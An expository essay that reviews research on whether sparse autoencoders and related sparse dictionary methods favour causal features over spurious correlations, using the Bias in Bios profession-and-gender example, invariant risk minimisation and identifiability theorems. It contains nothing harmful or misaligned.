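# Whether sparse dictionary methods favour causal features over spurious correlations in neural representations

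## Causal features, spurious features and sparse dictionaries

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and people can't tell by looking at them what information about the input they contain. Sparse dictionary methods try to make these lists readable by expressing each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing, such as a topic, a language or a person's gender. The best-known of these methods, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is widely used to study language models.

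Networks also learn spurious correlations in their training data. If most pictures of cows show grass, a network may learn to detect cows by the presence of grass. A dictionary that captured the cow features and left out the grass features would help people explain or repair such a network, and the preference for few active directions might favour that result. Whether it does depends partly on which of two senses of "causal" used in this research is meant, because a feature can be causal in one sense but not the other.

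### Predicting a profession from a biography

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives a concrete case, using 397,340 online biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations. A classifier has to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. In the paper's made-up example, the rest of the biography of a nurse called Nancy Lee mentions that she graduated from Lehigh University and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. "Patient support" is a good reason to guess that she is a nurse. "She" is also a good reason, statistically, in data where nurses are mostly women. Telling the two clues apart requires a biography of a man with the same career.

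The classifiers in that study used both. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other gender words, the predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the test biographies, depending on how they had encoded the text. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting the gender words narrowed such gaps but did not close them, because a separate classifier could still guess a person's gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" served as proxies for the deleted words. Information about gender is spread too widely through a biography to remove word by word, which is one reason to look inside the network instead.

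Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained profession classifiers on data containing only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and the person's gender in 87.4%. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 67.7% and 81.9%. In the group where each classifier did worst, accuracy fell to 24.4% for Pythia-70M and 18.2% for Gemma-2-2B.

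It is hard to call this a mistake by the classifier, because telling professors from nurses and telling men from women are the same task in the training set, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. The language models still represented profession, since classifiers that Marks and colleagues trained on the balanced data identified it correctly 93% and 95% of the time.

### Activations, atoms and superposition

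An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. The classifiers of Marks and colleagues are simple linear functions of activations. Researchers call such a classifier a *probe* when they train it to find out whether a property can be read from activations. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

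Sparse dictionaries rest on an assumption about how the information sits in the vector. According to the linear representation hypothesis, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, formalise it, the activation for an input x is a weighted sum,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly its feature is present in x. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the active features might include tennis, each player's name, an event in England and a decisive win, while nearly all other zᵢ(x) would be zero. A true elementary feature with its own direction is called an *atom*, assuming that such features exist and that the decomposition is unique.

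The additive view has some direct support. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the match was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples are not many, and additivity alone does not establish that there are atoms, but we would expect additivity if there were.

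A text has far more properties than an activation has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks handle this through *superposition*, using overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The overlap causes interference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-dimensional activation holds three features: nursing in the direction (1, 0), professorship in the direction (0, 1), and female in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A man's biography that is purely about nursing gives the activation (1, 0). Projecting it onto the "female" direction yields 0.6, although nothing in the text is about a woman.

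Sparsity helps to identify which features produced an activation. If only a few features are active at a time, most of the possible explanations use more features than necessary. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could mean "female" at strength 1, or nursing at 0.6 together with professorship at 0.8, and a method that looks for the shortest description picks "female". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory behind this. For a linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width has to grow almost with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation can recover them with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

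The toy example also shows that sparsity can give the wrong answer. If the text really was about a man who teaches nursing, with those two strengths, the shortest description is wrong. Preferring the shortest description works only when it happens to match how the world, or the network, is actually structured.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and the rule for choosing among them at the same time. In the notation of *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where x now stands for the activation, the encoder computes a *sparse code* z = g(Wᵀx + b_e) in a single pass. The function g sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b_d. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a learned direction, and a direction together with its entry in the code is a *latent*. A latent may match one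 atom, a mixture of several, or none. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia have 64 times as many, and the ready-made ones they used for Gemma have eight times as many.

In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

summed over a large number of activations. The squared error rewards a close reconstruction. Leaving out a feature of strength a, when no other latent covers for it, costs about a² each time the feature occurs, so features that are strong and frequent earn their place most easily. The L1 term, the sum of the absolute entries of the code, rewards a short description. It stands in for L0, the plain count of active latents, which gradient methods cannot minimise directly. Training also has to limit the length of the columns of D, since otherwise it could shrink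 every entry of the code and lengthen the directions to compensate.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. For a feature of strength a that has its own unit-length latent and no overlap with others, minimising (a − c)² + λc over the entry c gives c = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The penalty therefore removes features of strength λ/2 or less from the code and shrinks the entries of stronger ones by λ/2.

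Other versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries, for a fixed k, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder penalises L0 directly, using an approximation that lets gradients through. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each choice builds in assumptions about how concepts are represented. The standard ReLU and JumpReLU encoders both assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. A dictionary tends to miss concepts that do not fit its encoder's assumptions.

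The objective does not include the profession, the setting a biography comes from, or the network's output. If sparse dictionaries do favour causal features, they must do so indirectly, through how strong those features are, how often they occur, and what they occur with.

### Two meanings of "causal"

One sense of "causal" concerns the world that the data come from. "Patient support" points to a nurse whether most nurses in a hospital are men or women, but "she" does so only when most are women. A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label survives such a change, and *spurious* if it predicts the label in the training data only through a correlation that can break. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a method is later used on, and such shifts expose spurious features.

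Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known formal version of this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that the training data come from separate environments, such as different countries or years. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. A representation of the input is invariant if the same classifier on top of it is the best possible in every environment. Grass fails this condition because the best classifier based on it differs between the two countries. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the representation that predicts best while meeting the condition. In practice, it adds to the ordinary training error a penalty that grows if rescaling the predictor's output would reduce the error in any one environment.

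One of their examples shows why ordinary training relies on spurious features. Let X₁ have variance σ², which differs between environments. Let Y be X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The least-squares prediction of Y from both puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect; with σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. The effect is the better predictor in both environments, but its weight changes between them. Predicting from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. This is less accurate on the training data than predicting from both, but only its error stays bounded if somebody tampers with X₂.

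Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on the biographies. They took ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female job, and built two training environments in which a person's gender matched the stereotype for the job in 99% and 80% of cases. At test time they reversed the association. Ordinary training averaged 43.35% accuracy, worse than chance, and IRM averaged 78.78%. They note that the gain depends on the environments differing, because IRM reduces to ordinary training when the correlation is equally strong in both. The same problem arises when the data contain only male professors and female nurses, since there is no second environment in which the correlation differs. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which IRM brought no consistent benefit when the environments had not been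 deliberately designed. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, examine when a few training environments are enough to secure invariance across a broader set.

"Invariant" is also a safer term than "cause of the label", because a person's job shapes their biography. Taken literally, "patient support" is an effect of the profession, just as X₂ is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues show that invariance identifies the direct causes of the label when the environments include interventions on any variable except the label itself. Over a narrower range of changes, an effect of the label can also be stable, which is enough for the biographies.

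The other sense of "causal" concerns the network. A feature is *mediating* if altering it inside the network changes the network's output. Marks and colleagues measure this by the indirect effect of an internal quantity a on some measure m of the output:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x).

The "do" means that the researcher runs the network on x but overwrites a with another value a′. The researcher can take a′ from a second input, for instance by giving a its value for "the teachers" while the network reads "the teacher", and see whether the prediction moves from "is" towards "are". Setting a to zero or to its average instead is called an *ablation*. This sense of "causal" does not involve environments or facts about nurses. It needs its own test because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a latent that people can describe well in words may not be one the network uses.

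### A shortcut can be a cause

Gender is both spurious and mediating in the biased classifier. The classifier relies mostly on gender, which fails as a predictor once the data include male nurses. Profession is nearly the opposite. It is the stable signal, and the activations encode it well enough for a classifier trained on balanced data to reach 93% accuracy, but it affects the biased classifier's output much less.

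What follows for the dictionary is easiest to see in the algebra. Marks and colleagues write an activation as x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, where fᵢ is the strength of latent i, vᵢ its direction, b a constant and ε whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If the classifier's score is the linear function w·x, apart from a constant, then

w·x = Σ fᵢ(w·vᵢ) + w·b + w·ε.

The classifier's reliance on gender has to appear somewhere on the right-hand side. Either some latents carry it, or it falls into the error term, and then the dictionary has failed to describe the very thing that drives the classifier. A dictionary faithful to a biased classifier must include the bias. The latents that Marks and colleagues found bear this out. Among the 67 with the largest estimated effects on the Pythia classifier, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote female-associated language;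 for Gemma it was 43 of 46. These are human judgements made latent by latent, but the proportions leave little doubt about what the classifiers were using. (They also made it possible to remove much of the gender signal afterwards.)

A dictionary that dropped spurious features would help someone who wants predictions that hold up in a new hospital, but it would hide the answer from someone who wants to know why the classifier turned down a male nurse.

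The claim that sparse dictionaries favour causal features therefore involves three questions, and evidence on one settles little about the others. The first is whether the dictionary gives the causal and the spurious feature separate latents. This depends on the data as well as the method because, as Peng and colleagues note, nothing can disentangle two atoms that always occur together in the data. The second is whether the dictionary keeps the causal feature over the spurious one when it cannot keep everything, for example by losing "she" before "patient support". The third is whether changing the latents changes the network's output. Good scores on the usual evaluations do not guarantee that it does. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

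## Why sparsity might favour causal features

A sparse autoencoder trains on activations alone, so any preference for causal features has to come from assumptions built into the method. The method needs some assumption because many different sets of underlying features can explain the same data. Sparsity is a natural candidate because it has long been used in the study of vision, and research on causality relies on related ideas.

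### Many explanations for the same data

The problem already appears in factor analysis, a statistical method that models each observation as x = Bz plus noise, where the vector z holds a few hidden factors and the matrix B describes how they combine. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that (BP)(Pᵀz) = Bz for any rotation matrix P, so a rotated set of factors with a matching matrix produces the same observations. If the original factors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, so are the rotated ones, and we cannot tell the two sets apart, however much data we have. For example, if two such factors in a biography were nursing content and female-associated language, a model built from "nursing plus female" and "female minus nursing" would fit just as well.

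The problem gets worse if the factors can combine nonlinearly. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, even when the hidden factors have to be statistically independent. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, for any two observed variables there is a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, if the observed variables are a child's age and height, the child's height percentile for their age is independent of age, so age and that percentile would pass as the two hidden factors. By the same construction, so would height and the child's age percentile among children of that height.

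In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the argument to *disentangled* representations, in which each coordinate follows a single factor. They proved that, for any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth joint distribution, there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new coordinate depends on every factor but the joint distribution stays the same. Data generated from the mixed version look the same as data generated from the original, so a method that works from the data alone gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

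Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors. The methods were variational autoencoders with ten latent dimensions and no sparsity penalty, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about SAEs. The theorem is more relevant because it implies that an unsupervised method needs both a preference for certain solutions and data for which those solutions are the right ones.

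### What sparse coding adds

Sparse coding favours descriptions that use few features, on the assumption that the data can be described this way. Olshausen and Field conjectured in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Their algorithm minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, and L1 was one of the penalties they tried. They trained 192 basis functions on small patches of ten outdoor scenes. Most of the functions became short, oriented edges, similar to the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis, which captures only pairwise correlations, produced patterns spread across the whole patch.

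Edges found in photographs can't be checked against a known answer, so the tests on artificial images are more informative here. Olshausen and Field built these images from known components that were rarely active, and the algorithm recovered the components even when they overlapped.

Under an L1 penalty, an activation of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if it lies along an axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between two axes. Factors that are usually zero produce activations that form a cross, so the average penalty is lowest when the axes line up with the arms of the cross. Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance produce a round cloud, and rotating the axes doesn't change the average penalty.

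This avoids the rotation problem but not the nonlinear one, because the mixed versions in Locatello and colleagues' theorem can bend the space as well as rotate it. Klindt and colleagues therefore argue in two steps. First, they use theorems stating that a trained classifier's activations are a linear function of the underlying factors. Sparse coding can then recover the factors, apart from their order. The first step requires that the activations preserve all information about the factors, and that every factor matters for the task the network learned. A shortcut feature meets the second condition as well as a causal one does. For example, gender matters to a biased profession classifier.

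Some evidence suggests that people find sparse codes easier to read. Klindt and colleagues cite tests in which people had to pick out the word that did not belong among words scoring high on the same dimension. In Faruqui and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 57% with ordinary word vectors to 71% with sparse ones. In Murphy and colleagues' test, precision rose from 46% to 92%, but their sparse vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans only about as well as the dense ones.

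Even a method that perfectly recovered the underlying factors would not favour causal features in the biographies. Gender is as real a factor in them as profession, so the method would return both. Sparsity would favour one over the other only if it were linked to what stays stable when conditions change.

### Sparse changes between settings

One proposed link between sparsity and causality comes from *causal representation learning*, the attempt to learn from raw data variables suited to causal reasoning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a position paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, states the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of the causal mechanisms behind it. A mechanism here is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes.

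Their example is a set of weather stations, where altitude influences temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of high stations and 20% of low ones count as cold. If half of the stations in one country are high, then half are cold, and 80% of the cold ones are high. If 80% of the stations in the other country are high, then 68% are cold, and 94% of the cold ones are high. A model that predicts temperature from altitude therefore needs only a new share of high stations when it moves between countries, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature needs both a new share of cold stations and new odds that a station is high given its temperature.

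Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, proved that sparse changes can reveal which of two variables causes the other. If either the distribution of the cause or the distribution of the effect given the cause changes, then both distributions in the reversed description change. The causal direction is therefore the one in which exactly one distribution changes. For larger sets of variables, they count how many conditional distributions change between pairs of environments. The true causal graph has the lowest count, and with enough sparsely changing environments it is very likely to be the only graph that does. The proofs assume, among other things, that no unmeasured common cause varies within an environment.

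*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) notes that a causal model needs only partial updating after a shift, while a non-causal one may need refitting throughout. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) uses how quickly a model adapts as a training signal. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds the assumption of sparse shifts into a statistical model, using a prior under which any given mechanism is unlikely to shift in a new domain.

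This is the closest connection between sparsity and invariant features. A method that looked for descriptions in which little changes could favour "patient support" over "she", because the link between "she" and nursing depends on whom hospitals hire. It would also need data from before and after a change in hiring. Perry and colleagues start with measured variables, such as altitude, whereas a dictionary method has the harder task of discovering its variables.

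### Tasks that depend on few factors

Sparsity can also help recover the underlying factors when labels are available. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) assume that there are many prediction tasks, each depending on only a few factors, and that different tasks depend on different factors. They learn one representation for all the tasks and a linear predictor for each, and they limit each predictor to as many inputs as its task needs. A representation whose coordinates mix several factors could also fit the labels, but its predictors would need more inputs. Under their assumptions, the best representation has one coordinate per factor, although the order and scale of the coordinates are arbitrary.

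The guarantee requires a lot of labelled data and, in theory, infinitely many tasks. For each factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others, and the weights on the relevant factors must vary freely from task to task. But the factors don't have to be independent, which is valuable because a spurious correlation is a dependence between factors. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple artificial images. Their method still recovered the factors when they were strongly correlated, while a comparison method that assumes independence did much worse.

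In one simulation, where the label depended on 5% of the factors and there were few training examples, an L1-penalised regression predicted better from separated factors than from a linear mixture of them. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

Sparse dependence does not by itself favour profession over gender. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a predictor can be perfect using either feature alone. The theorem avoids this case by requiring the factors to vary separately and by using many tasks.

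### Three kinds of sparsity and one rotation

The word "sparse" refers to three different properties in these arguments, and one small example can show all of them. In it, p is the strength of nursing content in a text and g is the strength of female-associated language. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (p + g)/√2 and v = (g − p)/√2. The table shows three situations in both sets of coordinates.

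| Kind of sparsity | Situation | True basis (p, g) | Rotated basis (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity: few features are active per input | A text contains nursing content only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Sparse change: a new setting alters few factors | An intervention raises g by 1 and leaves p alone | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Sparse dependence: a label depends on few factors | Weights for predicting a label equal to p | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |

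In each row, the true basis needs one non-zero number and the rotated basis needs two, so a penalty on non-zero numbers would favour the true basis. But the result in the first row depends on which text is chosen. A text with p = g = 1 has the code (1, 1) in the true basis and (1.41, 0) in the rotated basis, so here sparse activity favours the rotated basis. The intervention gives the same result for both texts, since raising g by 1 changes one coordinate in the true basis and two in the rotated basis whether the text started at (0, 0) or at (1, 1).

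Real data can also have some of the three properties without the others. Length and formality are never zero in a text, so a code made of them is always dense, but an editor can change one without changing the other. Conversely, each article in a newspaper may have only a handful of active features, but moving from the sports pages to the cookery pages changes how often thousands of features occur.

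The theoretical results assume different kinds of sparsity. Olshausen and Field, and the second step of the argument by Klindt and colleagues, rely on sparse activity. The work of Schölkopf's group on mechanism shifts relies on sparse change, as do Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They prove that if pairs of texts differ in varied enough ways, mixing the factors always increases the expected number of coordinates that change. Lachapelle and colleagues rely on sparse dependence.

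An ordinary SAE enforces only sparse activity, through its L1 penalty or its limit on active latents, so it does not inherit the guarantees that come from the other two kinds of sparsity. Lachapelle and colleagues note that dictionary learning makes the representation sparse, whereas they learn a dense representation and make the predictors sparse. Joshi and colleagues state that SAEs are not guaranteed to be *identifiable* without further assumptions, meaning that they might not recover the true factors even with unlimited data.

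### What the loss does not depend on

The main objection to a causal bias is that both terms of the SAE loss, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, depend only on the dictionary and the activations. The outside world therefore affects the average loss only through the distribution of activations. If two causal structures produce the same distribution, every dictionary has the same average loss under both, so the same dictionary is best for both.

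Different causal explanations often fit the same correlation. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, people who own laptops buy rucksacks for them, and a web shop mistakenly recommends a laptop to someone looking for a laptop rucksack. Knowing about either purchase reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount, so this measure of association does not show which caused which. Similarly, if storks and births are correlated, storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, the observed frequencies are consistent with all three explanations.

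Suppose that two researchers use the same activations from biographies of male professors and female nurses, one to train a profession classifier and the other to train a gender classifier. Female-associated language is spurious for the first classifier, and nursing vocabulary is spurious for the second. Both researchers get the same dictionary because the dictionary's training loss does not include the label, so a dictionary that favoured the valid feature for one would favour the spurious feature for the other.

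The objection also applies to mediating features. Two networks could be identical up to the layer where a researcher trains the dictionary and differ after it, so the same latent might control the output of one and have no effect in the other. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues note in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that users of SAEs have to alter features one at a time, after training, to find out which ones affect behaviour.

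A distribution sometimes carries information about causal direction. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that in linear models, non-Gaussian variables can make both the hidden factors and the direction of an effect identifiable. This is relevant to sparse dictionaries because sparse factors are strongly non-Gaussian. But a method has to use that information, for example by fitting the model in both directions and comparing the results, and the SAE loss does not compare causal directions. If the loss is lower for a dictionary that matches the causes, that is because the dictionary reconstructs the activations well with a short code.

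Adding data from several hospitals would not supply the missing information either if the loss sums over all the activations without recording where each came from. In their own setting, Perry and colleagues compare environments in pairs because the changes are no longer sparse when many environments are pooled. Two environments may differ in only one mechanism, but across a large collection nearly every mechanism has changed somewhere.

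### How separate latents could still help

The objection rules out a built-in preference for causes of the label, but sparsity could still help indirectly, which is probably the best remaining argument for it. If the causal and spurious features end up in separate latents, a person or a second algorithm with more information can choose between them.

In the rotated example, suppose a researcher wants to remove gender from the code of a text with p = 1 and g = 0. In the true basis, setting g to zero correctly leaves the code unchanged. In the rotated basis, the researcher might set u to zero, because u rises with female-associated language. Converting the result back gives p = 0.5 and g = −0.5. The edit has removed half of the nursing content, and the text now counts as less female than one that doesn't mention gender.

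Separating the factors in a representation does not by itself make a predictor rely on the causal ones. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a linear predictor fitted in the ordinary way, without a sparsity penalty, makes the same predictions from separated factors as from any invertible linear mixture of them. A classifier trained on biased biographies would therefore rely on gender just as much after the factors were separated. Separation helps when somebody deletes the gender latent, or fits a sparse predictor to a few labels from a setting where the correlation with gender is broken.

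For this to work, the network has to represent profession and gender roughly linearly, in separate directions, and the sparsest description of the activations has to use those directions. Mathematicians have found conditions under which a sparse code is unique, but whether a language model's activations meet them is an empirical question. The two features also have to occur separately often enough in the dictionary's training data. This is easier to achieve because the dictionary and the classifier can be trained on different data. General text includes male nurses even if the classifier's training data does not.

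Both features must also be strong and frequent enough for each to get its own latent, and researchers need a way to tell whether the dictionary has separated them. Lachapelle and colleagues warn against using performance on held-out data to choose the strength of a sparsity penalty, because a mixed representation can fit the data as well as a separated one. Choosing λ for an SAE is similarly difficult, since a dictionary can do well on both reconstruction error and L0 with latents that combine nursing and gender.

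## Whether representations are built from unique atomic features

How a network represents profession and gender partly determines whether the sparsest description of its activations separates them. Peng and colleagues have stated the linear representation hypothesis precisely enough to prove theorems about it and test some of its predictions. Their results show what sparsity could recover, and in what order, if the hypothesis were true.

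### The hypothesis in exact form

With the directions of the M atoms as the columns of a matrix A, the weighted sum of atoms becomes, for every input x,

f(x) = Az(x),

where z(x) is a list of M strengths, none of them negative and at most K of them above zero. M is the size of the dictionary, and K is its description length. Because M is much larger than the activation's dimension d, many different lists of strengths can produce the same activation. For the hypothesis to say anything definite, only one of those lists should be sparse.

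The usual way to secure this is the *restricted isometry* condition. As Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write it for a dictionary D,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k non-zero entries. In words, a mixture of a few directions has roughly the same length as the code that produced it. Any small group of directions behaves almost like a set of perpendicular axes, although the whole set cannot.

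Peng and colleagues need only the lower bound in the condition, but for groups twice as large: ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The factor of two is needed because the difference between two codes with K active entries can have 2K non-zero entries. If both codes gave the same activation, A would map their difference to zero, which the condition rules out unless the codes are equal. If both codes reconstruct an activation only to within an error ε, they can differ by at most 2ε/γ.

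In the earlier example, with nursing at (1, 0), professorship at (0, 1) and female at (0.6, 0.8), the condition holds with γ = 0.44 if only one feature can be active at a time, because no two of the three directions come close to cancelling. It fails if two can be active, because 0.6 times nursing plus 0.8 times professorship minus female is zero. This is why the activation (0.6, 0.8) was ambiguous.

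Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once d is larger than some multiple of the logarithm of M. But the directions in a trained network aren't random, and nobody can check every group of 2K directions in a large dictionary.

The condition also rules out pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. If a network stored gender on a single axis, with female-associated language at one end and male-associated language at the other, equal amounts of the two would cancel, so they could not both be atoms. Nelson and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs.

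### Knowing the dictionary and having to learn it

Restricted isometry settles the problem of finding the code for a given activation when the dictionary is already known. Interpretability research faces a harder problem because the dictionary is unknown, so the method has to work out both the directions and the codes from the activations. This requires both a good set of directions and data in which those directions appear in enough different combinations.

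Mathematicians have proved that this harder problem can have a unique solution (standard references include Gribonval and Schnass, 2010, and Hillar and Sommer, 2015). *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts one such theorem to sparse autoencoders. Its condition on the dictionary is weaker than restricted isometry, requiring only that two different codes with k active entries never give the same activation. The theorem states that, for some collection of k·C(m, k)² codes, any two dictionaries that exactly reproduce the resulting activations are the same up to the order and scale of their directions. Here m is the number of directions and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them.

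Song and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. The formula gives 940,800 codes for this case, but they used 50,000 activations. A TopK autoencoder still found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A standard autoencoder reached 0.63. The TopK version was given the correct number of directions and the correct number of active ones, an advantage researchers don't have with a language model. With 131,072 directions and 32 active, the formula gives about 10²⁵⁸ codes. No corpus could satisfy the theorem at that scale, so recovery there has to be tested experimentally.

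Finding the right directions does not guarantee the right codes either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same "nursing" direction but activate its latent on different biographies. To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require restricted isometry only for the combinations of latents that the autoencoder uses, a condition researchers can measure. The data must also be varied enough; in particular, no two latents may always occur together.

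### One efficient dictionary

Peng and colleagues build on older uniqueness results that compare dictionaries with the same M and K. In practice, researchers choose both numbers without knowing the true ones, so Peng and colleagues ask whether a dictionary with a different size or description length could describe the activations just as well.

Under their assumptions, no dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can have a shorter description length than the atoms, and one with fewer directions must have a description length at least twice that of the atoms. They explain this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person wants to describe a tree standing alone, which takes "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Similarly, a latent for "female nurse" saves space until a male nurse has to be represented.

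Leaving atoms out of a dictionary can far more than double the number of active latents it needs. Peng and colleagues show that for almost every choice of atomic directions, an exact dictionary that is smaller than the full set of atoms by a fraction q needs at least 1 + (d − 1)q active latents on some input, where d is the dimension of the activations. One of the models they tested has 3,072-dimensional activations, so a dictionary 10% smaller than the full set would need at least 309 active latents for some text. The autoencoders in their experiments had between 32 and 128.

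The theorem's richness assumption is strong, because it requires every combination of K atoms to occur in some possible input and the strengths within each combination to vary freely. Smith's essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* shows why this matters with the example of a network that represents coloured shapes using three colour directions and three shape directions. A large dictionary could instead learn nine directions, one for each pair, such as "red circle".

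The nine-direction dictionary needs one active latent per picture, while the true one needs two. If red and circle always have the same relative strength, the one-latent description is also exact, so the theorem's conclusion fails. If redness can vary while circularity stays the same, a single "red circle" direction can't reproduce all the activations. Many properties of interest are closer to the fixed-strength case. For example, a biography usually either is or isn't about a nurse, and the same goes for whether it is about a woman. If the network represents both properties with fairly constant strengths, sparsity may well favour a combined "female nurse" direction.

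### Recovery in order of prevalence

Any dictionary that researchers can train is probably too small to hold every atom, so it can only approximate the activations. The *recovery principle* of Peng and colleagues covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all atoms after the m most common ones. They call T(m) the tail mass. It is the average number of active atoms per text that a dictionary of size m would miss if it kept the m most common. The theorem says that a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i, in both its direction and its pattern of activity, whenever

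pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M.

A dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms has an error at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary that can't represent a common atom i makes an error whenever that atom occurs, for a total proportional to pᵢ. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), the second dictionary is far from the best possible one. The theorem assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the best error, that researchers have chosen the right K, and that the strengths of active atoms vary freely. None of these is guaranteed for an actual autoencoder.

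The guarantee is also modest. If prevalence falls with rank i as i^(−α), with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows like m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. For α = 2 this is the square root of m, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the guaranteed number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

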